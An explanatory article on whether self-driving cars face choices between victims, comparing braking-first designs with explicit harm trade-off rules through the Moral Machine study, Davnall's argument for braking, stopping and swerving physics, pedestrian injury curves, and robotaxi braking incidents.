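# Do self-driving cars face choices between victims? Braking-first designs and explicit rules for trading off harm

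## The dispute, and how a self-driving car responds to a hazard

A self-driving car runs on an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do all the driving within their permitted conditions, with no human driver attending. Such cars already carry passengers in several American cities. Waymo, which started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has driven about 200 million miles this way, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Emergencies are certain over that distance, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers have argued since at least 2012 about what the car should do in one. Some think it should brake early and hard, and that it will almost never have to choose whom to hit. Others think designers should write rules in advance for how the car should distribute harm when some is unavoidable.

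A crash in Santa Monica, California, illustrates the dispute. On January 23, 2026, a child ran across the street towards a school from behind a double-parked SUV, and a Waymo car with no safety operator aboard hit the child. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child at the edge of the SUV and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The child stood up and walked to the sidewalk, with minor injuries. Waymo added that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The company has an obvious interest in that figure.

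To an engineer who favours braking, this is roughly a good outcome once a child is that close. Someone who wants written rules would also consider who else was nearby. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. Suppose the car could have missed the child by steering towards one of the other children, although neither Waymo nor the regulator describes such an option. Software that can steer would either do so or not, and people who want written rules think the public should be able to find out in advance which it would do and why.

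The regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation to find out whether the car had shown appropriate caution before the emergency, given that it was passing a school at drop-off time. A slower car might have avoided the emergency.

### How the trolley became a car

The worry about choosing victims comes from moral philosophy, particularly a 1967 essay by Philippa Foot. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, describes the two standard cases that grew out of it. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless an observer flips a switch to divert it to a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In the other, the observer can save the five only by pushing a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most philosophers accept flipping the switch, while most laypeople reject the push, although both acts kill one to save five. Philosophers compare the cases to work out what matters besides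 the number of deaths.

The trolley problem seems to carry over to self-driving cars, with a car in place of the trolley and a steering command in place of the switch. Rough Type's *Moral code* describes a scenario of the type that the psychologist Gary Marcus has considered, in which a car is crossing a bridge at 50 mph when a scuffle pushes three schoolchildren into the road. The car must either run them over or swerve off the bridge with its owner inside. Unlike the observer at the switch, who has seconds to decide, a programmer has years. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose defence of the thought experiment Roff quotes, concludes that programmers bear more responsibility for a bad outcome than a panicking driver does, because they had time to get it right. Lin also thinks unrealistic cases are useful for isolating a principle, such as whether killing is worse than letting die.

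The idea spread further than some of its early users wanted. In early 2012, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith used a trolley variation to make the modest point that engineers should not assume every design question has one right answer. Smith wrote in Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* (2015) that by the end of 2014 journalists, regulators and academics were asking "who to kill" more than anything else, and that an influential working group had briefly listed the trolley problem among the biggest barriers to full automation. road.cc quotes Dieter Zetsche, then chief executive of Daimler, asking a conference whether a car should sideswipe a mother with a stroller or an 80-year-old grandparent, and calling such questions "industry issues". According to Streetsblog's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025), they are still among the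 questions that heads of self-driving companies face most often.

### The Moral Machine

Much of the public knows the problem from the Moral Machine, a website that a team based at MIT built and put online in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported on 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made there.

A visitor saw two versions of one crash, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Different characters died in each, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they found preferable. In the paper's illustrated example, the brakes suddenly fail. If the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, its three passengers die: a man, a woman and a boy.

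The scenarios varied nine factors:

- humans or pets
- staying on course or swerving
- passengers or pedestrians
- more lives or fewer
- men or women
- young or elderly
- lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers
- fit or less fit people
- higher or lower social status

Each session had 13 dilemmas, one of them random. The other twelve focused on sex, age, fitness, status, species and number, with two dilemmas for each, while the software randomly varied the remaining three factors. With about 26 million possible dilemmas, hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

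Because so many factors varied at once, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For each factor, they took the probability that respondents spared characters with one attribute, subtracted the probability that they spared characters with the opposite attribute, and averaged over everything else. A result of zero would mean the attribute made no difference. The result for youth against old age was 0.49, so respondents spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly. The three strongest preferences were for humans over animals, for more lives over fewer, and for the young over the elderly. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak.

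Countries differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. Respondents in a group of countries that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia favoured the young much less than others did, while respondents in a largely Latin American group favoured them more. Among the 492,921 people who also filled in a survey about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed when respondents were divided by age, education, sex, income, politics or religion.

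This is an enormous record of opinion, but its participants were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers against treating it as definitive evidence of what societies want. Its relevance to engineering is less clear. Every character's identity and every death was certain, which they conceded was technologically unrealistic. Braking was also never an option, so a visitor could not choose to have the car slow down as much as possible and hit whoever was still there at 6 mph.

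Awad and colleagues responded to the complaint that such cases hardly ever happen by saying that their frequency is extremely hard to estimate, since drivers who die cannot report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. They also argued that people need to agree on the answer beforehand, however rare the cases are. Their argument supports having a policy but does not rule out simply braking as that policy.

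### "Slam on the brakes"

Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's self-driving car project, said in 2016 that in millions of automated miles the project's cars had never had to choose between hitting a baby stroller and hitting a grandmother. Such a choice would usually mean that the car had made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier, he said, and an engineer who wants to save lives should work on preventing that mistake. In the emergency itself, he said, the right response is "almost always 'slam on the brakes'". Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* quotes his remarks.

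Chatham's two reasons were that the system detects what is directly ahead with much higher confidence than what is to the side, and that it controls the car much more precisely when braking than when swerving. Both are claims about sensors and tyres, not morals, so measurement can support or refute them, and they could hold on a dry city street but be weaker elsewhere. They don't depend on the report that no dilemma had yet occurred. That report is weaker evidence, because it came from inside the company and a few million miles is a small sample for a rare event.

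Chatham said "almost always", and allowed that a "pretty extreme situation" could change the answer. Others have dropped the qualification. David Twohig, who used to work for Waymo, calls the dilemma a myth in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). The French magazine summarises the reasoning as being that, in theory, a self-driving car could never end up unable to prevent the accident. It then asks, "Vraiment?" ("Really?"). The doubt is fair, because a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked hard and still hit a child. Choices between victims may still be very rare, even though some collisions can't be prevented.

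### From sensor to brake

Whether a car "chooses" anything depends on what happens between a child appearing and the brakes engaging. During this interval, called the latency, a conventional system carries out a series of steps.

The car first senses its surroundings. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes the usual equipment as cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In Santa Monica, none of these sensors could pick up the child behind the SUV. Engineers call this occlusion, and no later step can make up for it entirely. Next, detection software picks out separate objects in the sensor data. Classification estimates whether each object is a pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or unknown, for example, and the estimate can be wrong. Tracking links an object's detections over time to calculate its speed and direction.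 Prediction then estimates where the object will go, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, the child may keep running or may stop.

All of this feeds the planner, the part of the software that compares possible paths for the car. The planner typically scores each path with a cost function, a formula that adds up penalties for risk, rule-breaking, discomfort and delay, and chooses the path with the lowest total. Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected if it happens. The last step, actuation, turns the chosen path into motion. The planner's command goes to an electronic brake controller, and the anti-lock and stability systems keep the wheels from skidding.

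Roff expected planners to use a partially observed Markov decision process. The car can't observe the true state of the street with certainty, so it assigns a probability to each state the street might be in and updates these probabilities with every new observation. This set of probabilities is called a belief, and a policy assigns an action to each belief. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Finding the best policy exactly takes too much computation, so engineers approximate it. Unlike the observer at the switch in the trolley problem, who decides once and knows what will follow, the car decides repeatedly under uncertainty.

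A choice about harm fits most naturally in the planner, because only the planner compares what would happen to different people on different paths. But an earlier step can also shift harm, because engineers have to set how sure the system must be that an object is real before it brakes. If this threshold is low, the car will brake for things that aren't there, and hard braking hurts people. BGR reports that Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, recorded 11 injuries in 2025, largely from aggressive braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after the car braked for no known reason. If the threshold is high, the car will sometimes brake too late for a child. Any threshold therefore trades the safety of people inside the car against the safety of people outside, even if the car never has to choose between victims.

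Some developers are replacing these separate steps with a single "end-to-end" AI system that turns sensor data into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on such systems brings risks, because even the best AI models still hallucinate. He is talking about rivals, so his claim warrants some skepticism. These systems complicate the dispute because a single network may contain no line of code that shows how it weighs one person's injury against another's. The weighing would result from training on examples and rewards that its developers chose.

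### Two designs, and three ways to put braking first

A car with a braking-first design responds to an imminent collision by staying in its lane and braking as hard as it can while keeping control. It swerves only into space it has established to be clear. An explicit harm-trade-off rule is a stated rule or formula in the planner that compares expected harm to different people and chooses a path accordingly. The two designs can respond differently to a choice between victims, where every available manoeuvre is expected to injure someone and different manoeuvres injure different people. In that situation, the braking-first car brakes in its lane, while a car with an explicit rule compares the expected harms and may steer.

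People who say "just brake" can mean at least three things. The strictest version is always to brake in a straight line. This rule is easy to state and test, and it doesn't involve comparing potential victims. But it would have the car hit a child even if the next lane were empty, which is hard to defend. Chatham's "almost always" allows exceptions.

A more plausible version is the braking-first design defined above, in which the car brakes unless a clear path exists. This design needs a threshold for "clear", because the car can only estimate the probability that the next lane is empty. If the threshold is 99%, the car will swerve to avoid the person ahead even when it has up to a 1% chance of hitting someone in the next lane.

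The loosest version has no special rule for emergencies. The car uses the same cost function as always, and braking usually has the lowest cost. In an early proposal of this kind, published on Robohub, Smith suggested weighting general rules of behaviour: decelerate, avoid humans, avoid obstacles, stay in the lane. Smith acknowledged that this would sometimes fail, but thought that getting the larger safety gains sooner justified the failures.

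Weights like these can determine who gets hurt, even if nobody intended that. In an invented example, a child is ahead of the car. Braking in lane has a 90% chance of hitting the child, with a harm of 10 on some scale, for a risk of 9. Swerving would miss the child but has a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist, with a harm of 60, for a risk of 6. On risk alone, the car swerves. But suppose the car also applies a penalty of 5 for leaving the lane, which an engineer may have chosen with ordinary lane-keeping in mind. This raises the swerve's total to 11, so the car brakes and probably hits the child. With a penalty of 2, the total would have been 8, and the car would have swerved, endangering the cyclist instead.

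A large part of the dispute is therefore about disclosure. If the planner scores paths this way, it already contains weights that divide risk between people, and the remaining question is whether the developer states and defends them. Roff, who considers the trolley problem a distraction, takes a similar position, that it is absurd to give a car a moral duty but reasonable to question the engineers who chose its objectives. Iyad Rahwan, one of the Moral Machine's creators, is on the other side of the dispute but reaches much the same view. In Prospect's *Driverless cars and a new kind of trolley problem*, he calls the trolley case an abstraction that stands for trade-offs in ordinary driving, such as where in the lane a car drives when cyclists are nearby.

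A car that brakes unless the way is clear will never steer at someone it has detected in order to spare someone else. A car that follows a cost function will do so whenever that option has the lowest total cost, and publishing the function's weights does not change this. A developer who tells the public that its cars simply brake should be able to say which design it uses.

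## Braking in lane compared with swerving

One of Andrew Chatham's two reasons for braking was that a car controls its motion much more precisely when it brakes than when it swerves. A school physics calculation of how much this matters supports him in slow city traffic, but less so as speed rises.

### The formulas

During the latency t, a car moving at speed v carries on at full speed. Once the brakes take effect it slows at a rate a, in metres per second squared (m/s²). Its stopping distance is

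d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Because the second term contains the square of the speed, a car going twice as fast needs four times the braking distance. If a person is standing at a distance D that is shorter than d, the car hits them at an impact speed of

√(v² − 2a(D − v·t))

Swerving is a matter of time. A car that accelerates sideways at a steady rate a_lat moves sideways by a distance y in

√(2y/a_lat)

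The time a car needs to move sideways does not depend on its forward speed. Moving over by two metres takes as long at 80 km/h as at 30 km/h, although the car travels much farther along the road at the higher speed.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how hard a car would have to brake or steer to escape a predicted collision. It calculates how far the car must move sideways as half the combined width of the car and the obstacle, plus a safety margin. A car 1.9 m wide would have to move 1.2 m plus the margin to avoid a person 0.5 m wide in the middle of its path.

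Braking and steering both depend on the tyres' grip, which has a limit:

a_x² + a_y² ≤ (μg)²

Here a_x is the braking deceleration, a_y is the sideways acceleration, g is gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ measures how well the tyres grip the road. A μ of about 0.8, which is reasonable for dry asphalt, allows a total acceleration of roughly 8 m/s². The car can use all of this for braking, all of it for steering, or some for each.

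### A pedestrian 12 metres ahead

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph), with a latency of 0.3 seconds and enough grip to brake at 8 m/s². It needs about 16 m to stop, including 4 m before the brakes take effect. If a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead and the car brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h.

Suppose the car also steers, accelerating sideways at 6 m/s². The friction limit leaves √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3 m/s², for braking. The car reaches the pedestrian at about 38 km/h and has moved only about 1.2 m sideways. If the pedestrian was in the middle of its path, that is just enough to clear them. But real steering takes a moment to build up, so the corner of the car would probably hit the pedestrian, with about 60% more energy than if the car had only braked.

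A difference of 8 km/h in impact speed affects a pedestrian's risk of death. *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (2019), a meta-analysis of 20 studies, estimated that risk at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h, 10% at 37 km/h and 50% at 59 km/h. The odds of death rose by 11% for each extra km/h.

*A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States* (Monfort and Mueller, 2024) analysed 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022 and found lower risks than the meta-analysis did. The risk of death reached 10% at 50 km/h and 50% at 68 km/h. The paper's formula gives a risk of death of about 1% at 30 km/h and 2% at 38 km/h, and a risk of serious injury of 16% and 29% at the same speeds. Part of the gap between the two studies may come from sampling. Crash databases contain too many severe crashes, which Monfort and Mueller corrected for, and the meta-analysis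 found signs of publication bias in the studies it pooled. In both studies, the extra 8 km/h roughly doubles the risk of death.

Neither set of numbers applies directly to a child like the one in Santa Monica, since Monfort and Mueller excluded everyone under 16. They also found that as impact speed rose from 24 to 56 km/h, the risk of serious injury rose from 9% to 52% with a car of median height, but from 11% to 91% with a median pickup truck. Slowing down before impact is therefore even more important for a tall vehicle.

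### Davnall's argument for always braking

Rebecca Davnall, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, turned this physics into an argument that a self-driving car should never swerve in such an emergency. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, starts with a car in good working order that is about to crash. Whether it brakes straight or swerves, it will hit something, and neither of the things it might hit is another vehicle on the road. The argument goes roughly like this:

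1. The danger comes mainly from the car's own motion, so the car should lose as much speed as possible before it hits anything.
2. The tyres have a limited budget of grip, and steering uses up some of what braking needs. A swerving car therefore either hits harder or exceeds the budget and skids.
3. Other people can't easily predict what a skidding car will do. It may also spin and strike something with its side, which protects the people inside much less well than the front does.
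4. A swerve could be worth these risks only if the thing ahead mattered far more than the thing to the side, and if the car could tell. The car can't find out enough to justify this.
5. Designers have to pick a policy for every car of a model in advance, so they should judge it by its risks and not by how one crash happened to turn out.

Davnall cites figures from D. C. Richards on the danger of side impacts. In a crash at 30 mph, a driver's risk of death is 3% if the impact is frontal and 25% if it is from the side. At 40 mph the figures are 17% and 85%.

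Davnall also argues against settling the trolley problem first and adding probabilities afterwards. That approach would follow from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that we can first ask what would be right if we knew all the facts, and then ask separately how to deal with uncertainty. Davnall replies with Barbara Fried's example of a city deciding whether to build a sports stadium, where construction might kill a worker. The city is deciding how much to spend on safety while it builds, and every version of that decision involves risk. It isn't deciding whether to exchange a worker's life for entertainment.

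Davnall thinks the car is in a similar position. It can make a controlled stop, whose harm is fairly predictable, or swerve, which could go wrong in many ways. When the outcomes are uncertain, the two options no longer look equally bad, so the dilemma disappears.

This is a good reply to the trolley cases, but it still requires value judgements, because anyone who compares the risk of injuring a pedestrian with the risk of injuring a passenger has to decide how bad each injury would be. Davnall can say that the physical advantage of braking is usually so large that reasonable people would reach the same answer even if they weighed the injuries differently. Whether they would depends on the size of that advantage.

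### How much grip does steering use?

Swerving weakens braking less than Davnall suggests. Davnall writes that when a car turns and brakes, the two forces "are added together" as far as the tyre is concerned. With ordinary addition, steering at 6 m/s² would leave only 2 m/s² for braking, and the car in the example would hit the pedestrian at about 46 km/h. But the forces act at right angles, so they combine as vectors, like the two short sides of a right-angled triangle. This leaves 5.3 m/s² for braking, and the car hits at 38 km/h. Swerving still makes the impact worse, but by about half as much as ordinary addition would imply.

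Gentle steering reduces braking only slightly. At 3 m/s² sideways, the car keeps 7.4 m/s² of braking. It reaches the pedestrian at between 31 and 32 km/h, about 2 km/h faster than with straight braking, and has moved 0.7 m to the side. That is just enough to clear someone standing 0.6 m off-centre, though not someone in the middle of its path. A lane 3.3 m wide has 0.7 m to spare on each side of a car 1.9 m wide, so the car could brake hard and miss the off-centre pedestrian without leaving its lane. A rule requiring it to brake in a perfectly straight line would needlessly prevent this.

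The same arithmetic supports Davnall's argument about bends. An emergency stop in the middle of a corner could send a car straight on into oncoming traffic, but Davnall argues that this is a modest problem because cars take tight corners slowly. A car doing 50 km/h round a bend with a radius of 60 m needs about 3.2 m/s² of sideways acceleration to stay in its lane. That leaves 7.3 m/s² for braking, and the car needs less sideways acceleration as it slows.

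### Skids and certainty

Skids are also less of a threat in modern cars. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking, so the car still responds to steering during hard braking. Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a spin from developing. In a test-track study of drivers in cars with anti-lock brakes, NHTSA found that they tended to brake and steer at once in an emergency, and sometimes steered too much, but this did not send a significant number of them off the road in wet or dry conditions. An automated driving system isn't subject to panic, so it should do better than these drivers.

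Neither system can create grip, though. On ice, or on a patch of gravel that the sensors missed, a swerving car may end up far from where the planner intended. Davnall is right that small variations in the road surface are hard to measure from a moving car.

The premise about knowledge has a different weakness because it requires too much certainty. Davnall considers an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, where the only person around steps out in front of it. Davnall says that to swerve, the car would have to be certain that it would miss the pedestrian, that the grip was consistent and that the verge had no hidden bumps or ditches. Few roads would pass such a test. But braking hits the pedestrian, so by Davnall's own standard of comparing risks, the swerve only has to be less dangerous than braking. How much the car can know about who is in its way is a separate question, which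 doesn't arise when the verge is empty.

### When a swerve into clear space is better

Leaving out the latency, which is the same for both, stopping takes a distance of v²/(2a) and moving sideways by y takes v·√(2y/a_lat). The two are equal when

v = 2a·√(2y/a_lat)

At about 47 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs as much road to stop as it would need to move 2 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of 6 m/s². Above that speed, it needs less road to steer around a person than to stop before reaching them.

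This simplified calculation treats the car as a point that reaches full sideways acceleration as soon as the latency ends, on a flat, dry road, with the person standing still. The car is still moving sideways when it passes the person, so it needs more clear road to straighten out. However, the calculation also assumes that the car swerves without braking, although the friction limit would allow it to brake at 5.3 m/s² at the same time. If it does brake, the speed above which swerving takes less distance than stopping falls to about 37 km/h.

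| Speed | Distance to stop | To move 2 m sideways, no braking | To move 2 m sideways while braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 6.8 m | 9.3 m | 7.5 m |
| 50 km/h | 16.2 m | 15.5 m | 13.7 m |
| 80 km/h | 37.5 m | 24.8 m | 23.0 m |

All distances include the distance travelled during the 0.3 seconds of latency. At 30 km/h, there is no distance at which swerving would avoid a collision but braking wouldn't. At 50 km/h, the range of distances where only swerving would work is about 2.5 m long, and the pedestrian 12 m ahead is too close for either. At 80 km/h, that range is more than 14 m long.

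If a car doing 80 km/h has a pedestrian 25 m ahead and an empty lane beside it, braking in a straight line means hitting the pedestrian at about 51 km/h. On Monfort and Mueller's figures, that carries roughly a 10% risk of death and a better than even chance of serious injury. Braking and swerving clears the pedestrian by 2 m, but if the swerve fails and the car hits them, it does so at about 62 km/h, where the risk of death is around 30%. Counting only the pedestrian's risk of death, swerving is safer if it fails less than about one time in three. Risks to passengers or to someone hidden beside the road would lower the acceptable failure rate, but the swerve would still not have to be close to certain to work.

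Swerving offers less benefit in town. At 50 km/h with the pedestrian 14 m ahead, braking in lane already reduces the impact speed to about 21 km/h, where the risk of serious injury is around 8%.

In theory, swerving compares better with braking on a slippery road. Halving the grip doubles the braking distance but lengthens the distance needed to swerve by only about 40%, so the speed above which swerving without braking takes less distance than stopping falls from 47 to 33 km/h. But the car's estimate of the available grip is also least certain on slippery roads.

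*The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes the "last point" for evasive steering, the shortest distance from which a car can still steer round an obstacle at a given speed. At low speeds, a car that has passed this point may still have room to stop. At high speeds, the last chance to brake comes first, so a car that is too close to stop may still be able to steer round the obstacle.

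The speed above which swerving takes less distance than braking depends heavily on the assumed braking rate. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) puts it at 29 km/h for a car that brakes at 2 m/s², 41 km/h at 3 m/s² and 53 km/h at 4 m/s². These rates are at most half of what a car can manage in an emergency, so the low thresholds are a poor guide for a car that brakes as hard as it can. The paper is more useful on following distances, which it found could shrink by up to 42% if a car was allowed to swerve as well as brake.

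People seem to behave similarly. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) describes a computer model of human drivers in which the simulated driver tends to brake at low speeds and to swerve, with or without braking, at high ones. At 54 km/h, a longer gap to the vehicle ahead makes braking alone more likely. However, a habit that drivers share may not be the best response.

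In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) simulated a truck blocking the road at a T-junction and tested 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a dry road. Braking alone avoided the truck in 45% of them, while steering, which included controlled drifting in some runs, avoided it in 81%. The mean impact speed was 18.9 km/h with braking and about 9 km/h with steering. Steering always avoided the truck when the time to collision was more than 1.3 seconds, and rarely did when it was less than 0.7 seconds.

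However, the figures for braking may be too pessimistic. Arab and colleagues report that braking alone never avoided the truck at speeds above about 56 km/h. But by their formula for the stopping boundary, v/(2μg), a car doing 60 km/h on this road can stop in time if the truck is at least 0.85 seconds away. Their tests covered times of up to 2.95 seconds, although they excluded some combinations as infeasible. The advantage of steering could therefore be smaller than 36 percentage points.

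Swerving also requires free space beside the obstacle. When Arab and colleagues narrowed the gap beside the truck, swerving never helped, while braking helped half the time. They ran only eight tests of gap width, however. On very slippery roads, with a friction coefficient (μ) below 0.3 and one second left before impact, the car could not avoid the truck at any speed.

### Automatic emergency steering

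Ordinary cars already have a limited form of emergency steering. Kia's *Emergency Steering (Driver steering assist)* describes a system that works between about 40 and 85 km/h. It warns the driver of a collision and adds to the steering once the driver starts to steer away. It needs enough room for the manoeuvre, and a pedestrian or cyclist has to be moving in the same direction as the car or towards it, which excludes a child running across the road. The system also relies on the driver to decide whether to swerve, and an automated driving system has no driver to make that decision.

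Experimental cars can carry out an entire emergency swerve themselves. *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System* (2022) reports tests in which a car successfully moved into the next lane by steering, by braking some wheels harder than others, or by both. Uneven braking made up for the delay in the steering system, and the researchers thought it might be enough by itself.

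Deciding on the path quickly enough is harder. In *Dodging the Moose*, Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues (2026) tested a small electric car on a university campus by having an obstacle suddenly appear in front of it. The planner used model predictive control, a standard method that repeatedly computes the best sequence of moves over the next few seconds and carries out only the first. With limited computing power, it tended to steer too violently. In the most urgent test, at 25 km/h with the obstacle 1.4 seconds away, it found no way round. A simpler backup that steers as sharply as the car can, roughly as a startled driver might, got the car past.

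Gharavi and colleagues showed that a planner can run out of time, which is a problem for any car that relies on swerving. However, their tests don't establish that the car needed to swerve. At 25 km/h it had nearly 10 m of road left, and with the grip and latency used above it could have stopped in about 5 m. In several runs the planner even sped the car up to get round the obstacle. The tests were also run at low speed, and the researchers left changes in road grip for later work.

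In a worked example in their paper, changing the weights in the cost function changed the best response for the same car and obstacle. With equal weights on safety, stability, speed and steering effort, the best response was to steer at about half the maximum rate without braking. When the researchers gave more weight to safety and less to keeping up speed and avoiding hard steering, the best response was to steer at the maximum rate with 35% of maximum braking.

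### The oncoming truck

Davnall limits the firm conclusion to single-vehicle crashes and admits that traffic makes the problem harder. The most difficult example comes from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a self-driving car with five passengers. The car can avoid the truck only by swerving onto the pavement, where an elderly pedestrian is walking.

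Davnall says braking would do relatively little here, even if the car stopped, because the truck has its own momentum. If the truck is far enough away and the kerb is low, the car may do better to mount the kerb and then make an emergency stop. If the street is crowded or the truck's path is unpredictable, there may be nowhere safe to go. Davnall argues that braking is still unlikely to make matters worse, since it gives the truck driver more room to correct and a slower car can turn more sharply.

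Braking can do more than Davnall allows. When a car collides head-on with a truck ten times its mass, the car's velocity changes by about 90% of their closing speed. If both are doing 50 km/h, the change is about 91 km/h, which few people would survive. If the car has already stopped, the change is about 45 km/h (28 mph), close to the speed at which Richards put a driver's risk of death in a frontal impact at 3%. But only getting out of the way helps if the truck is very close or fast. The truck has to be about 45 m away when it starts coming at the car for the car to have time to stop, and a truck doing 90 km/h would still change the stopped car's velocity by about 82 km/h.

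The people in the car are much better protected than the person on the pavement. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) uses German crash data to estimate the closing speed at which different people face a 10% risk of serious injury from the front of a car. The estimate is 29 km/h for a pedestrian and 112 km/h for the driver of another car. A truck is far more dangerous than a car, so the second figure is too high for this case. Still, a car that mounts the pavement at speed endangers the pedestrian much more than a crash at that speed would endanger its passengers. A formula about tyres can't settle whether protecting five passengers could justify that danger, because this is a real choice between victims.

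### The tailgater

When a car brakes hard, the vehicle behind may run into it. Davnall thinks this risk is modest. The two vehicles start at about the same speed, so the impact should be gentle, and the car's boot absorbs some of it. The driver who was following too closely is also generally at fault in law.

The impact from behind isn't always gentle. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the driver behind hasn't reacted, the speed difference when they collide is √(2 × 8 × gap) m/s. That is about 20 km/h for a gap of 2 m, 32 km/h for 5 m and 41 km/h for 8 m, so a moderately close follower hits harder than a very close one. At 50 km/h, all of these collisions happen within a second and a half, which is about as long as many drivers take to react.

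Being rear-ended is usually worth it to avoid running over a pedestrian, but not to avoid a plastic sheet. Davnall considers a case in which a tarpaulin blows in front of a self-driving car while a large truck is tailgating the car. Braking lightly enough that the truck doesn't hit the car would give the best outcome. But the car would then have to judge which objects it can safely hit, and if it judges wrongly it could hit a person. Davnall cautiously favours a general policy of braking for whatever is ahead, while accepting that it will sometimes do more harm than good.

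Real cases are more complicated than the tarpaulin example. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a Waymo car in Phoenix that braked for a cat but still hit it. The cat ran off, and several cars then ran into the back of the Waymo and each other. An airbag went off, but no people were hurt.

Davnall's reassurance about car design doesn't cover motorcyclists, who have no crumple zone. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its vehicles braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌亚马逊自动驾驶翻车！安全员变身试验品* (2026) that Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to fix their braking, and that NHTSA later closed the case.

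### Injuries from hard braking

Braking can also hurt people when nothing hits the car, as it did Waymo's test drivers. In August 2026, TechCrunch published an analysis of injury records that companies had filed with the federal workplace safety agency. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* gives the total as at least 24 injuries to test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. According to 凤凰网, 16 were at Waymo's contractors and up to eight at Zoox, and collisions did not cause them. The injuries included whiplash, sprains and back pain.

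BGR reports that Zoox drivers described cars braking abruptly for debris that wasn't there. Other stops followed an internal fault that shut down the whole automated system. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles its cars had driven with human operators.

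The companies' point about scale is reasonable, but the records cover workers, so they can't show how often passengers get hurt. They also don't support swerving, since sudden swerves caused some of the injuries. They do show the harm from false alarms, which Davnall's argument leaves out because it assumes a crash is already certain.

A car also doesn't need to brake at full strength every time. To stop just short of a person at distance D, it needs a deceleration of v²/(2(D − v·t)), where v is its speed and t is the delay before it starts braking. At 50 km/h, with a pedestrian 17 m ahead, that is about 7.5 m/s², close to the tyres' limit. With the pedestrian 30 m ahead, it is 3.7 m/s², less than half that limit. A car that detects the pedestrian 13 m earlier can therefore stop without throwing its passengers forward, and the driver behind has more time to react.

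## How much safety comes from earlier and faster braking

Engineers base much of their case for braking on this benefit of early detection. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, by Julian De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez, argues that safety gains come from perceiving hazards and braking sooner rather than from ranking the people a car might hit. Crash data can test the first half of that claim. Braking sooner prevents a lot of harm, but much of self-driving cars' safety record seems to come from driving in ways that avoid the need for hard braking.

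### What half a second is worth

In the earlier example, a car doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian 14 m ahead hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h if its latency is 0.3 seconds. With a latency of 0.8 seconds, it hits at about 44 km/h, and with a latency of one second, it hits at nearly 50 km/h because the brakes have almost no time to work.

The extra half second uses 7 m of road, half of what was available. Based on Monfort and Mueller's injury figures, it raises the pedestrian's risk of serious injury from about 8% to about 40%. Steering made much less difference in the earlier example at this speed, changing the impact speed by about 8 km/h.

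Driving more slowly can have the same effect as reacting faster. The car would have stopped just short of the pedestrian from 46 km/h with a latency of 0.3 seconds, or from 36 km/h with a latency of 0.8 seconds. At this distance, reacting half a second sooner therefore makes up for driving about 10 km/h faster. A car that reacts quickly can lose its advantage over a slower-reacting driver if the car goes faster or the driver slows down.

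### Automatic emergency braking

Ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking offer the best test of braking alone, because a human who is no more sober or careful than before still does the rest of the driving. The system brakes when a collision is imminent and doesn't compare victims. Waymo estimates that it reduces crashes in which the equipped car runs into the vehicle ahead by about 50%.

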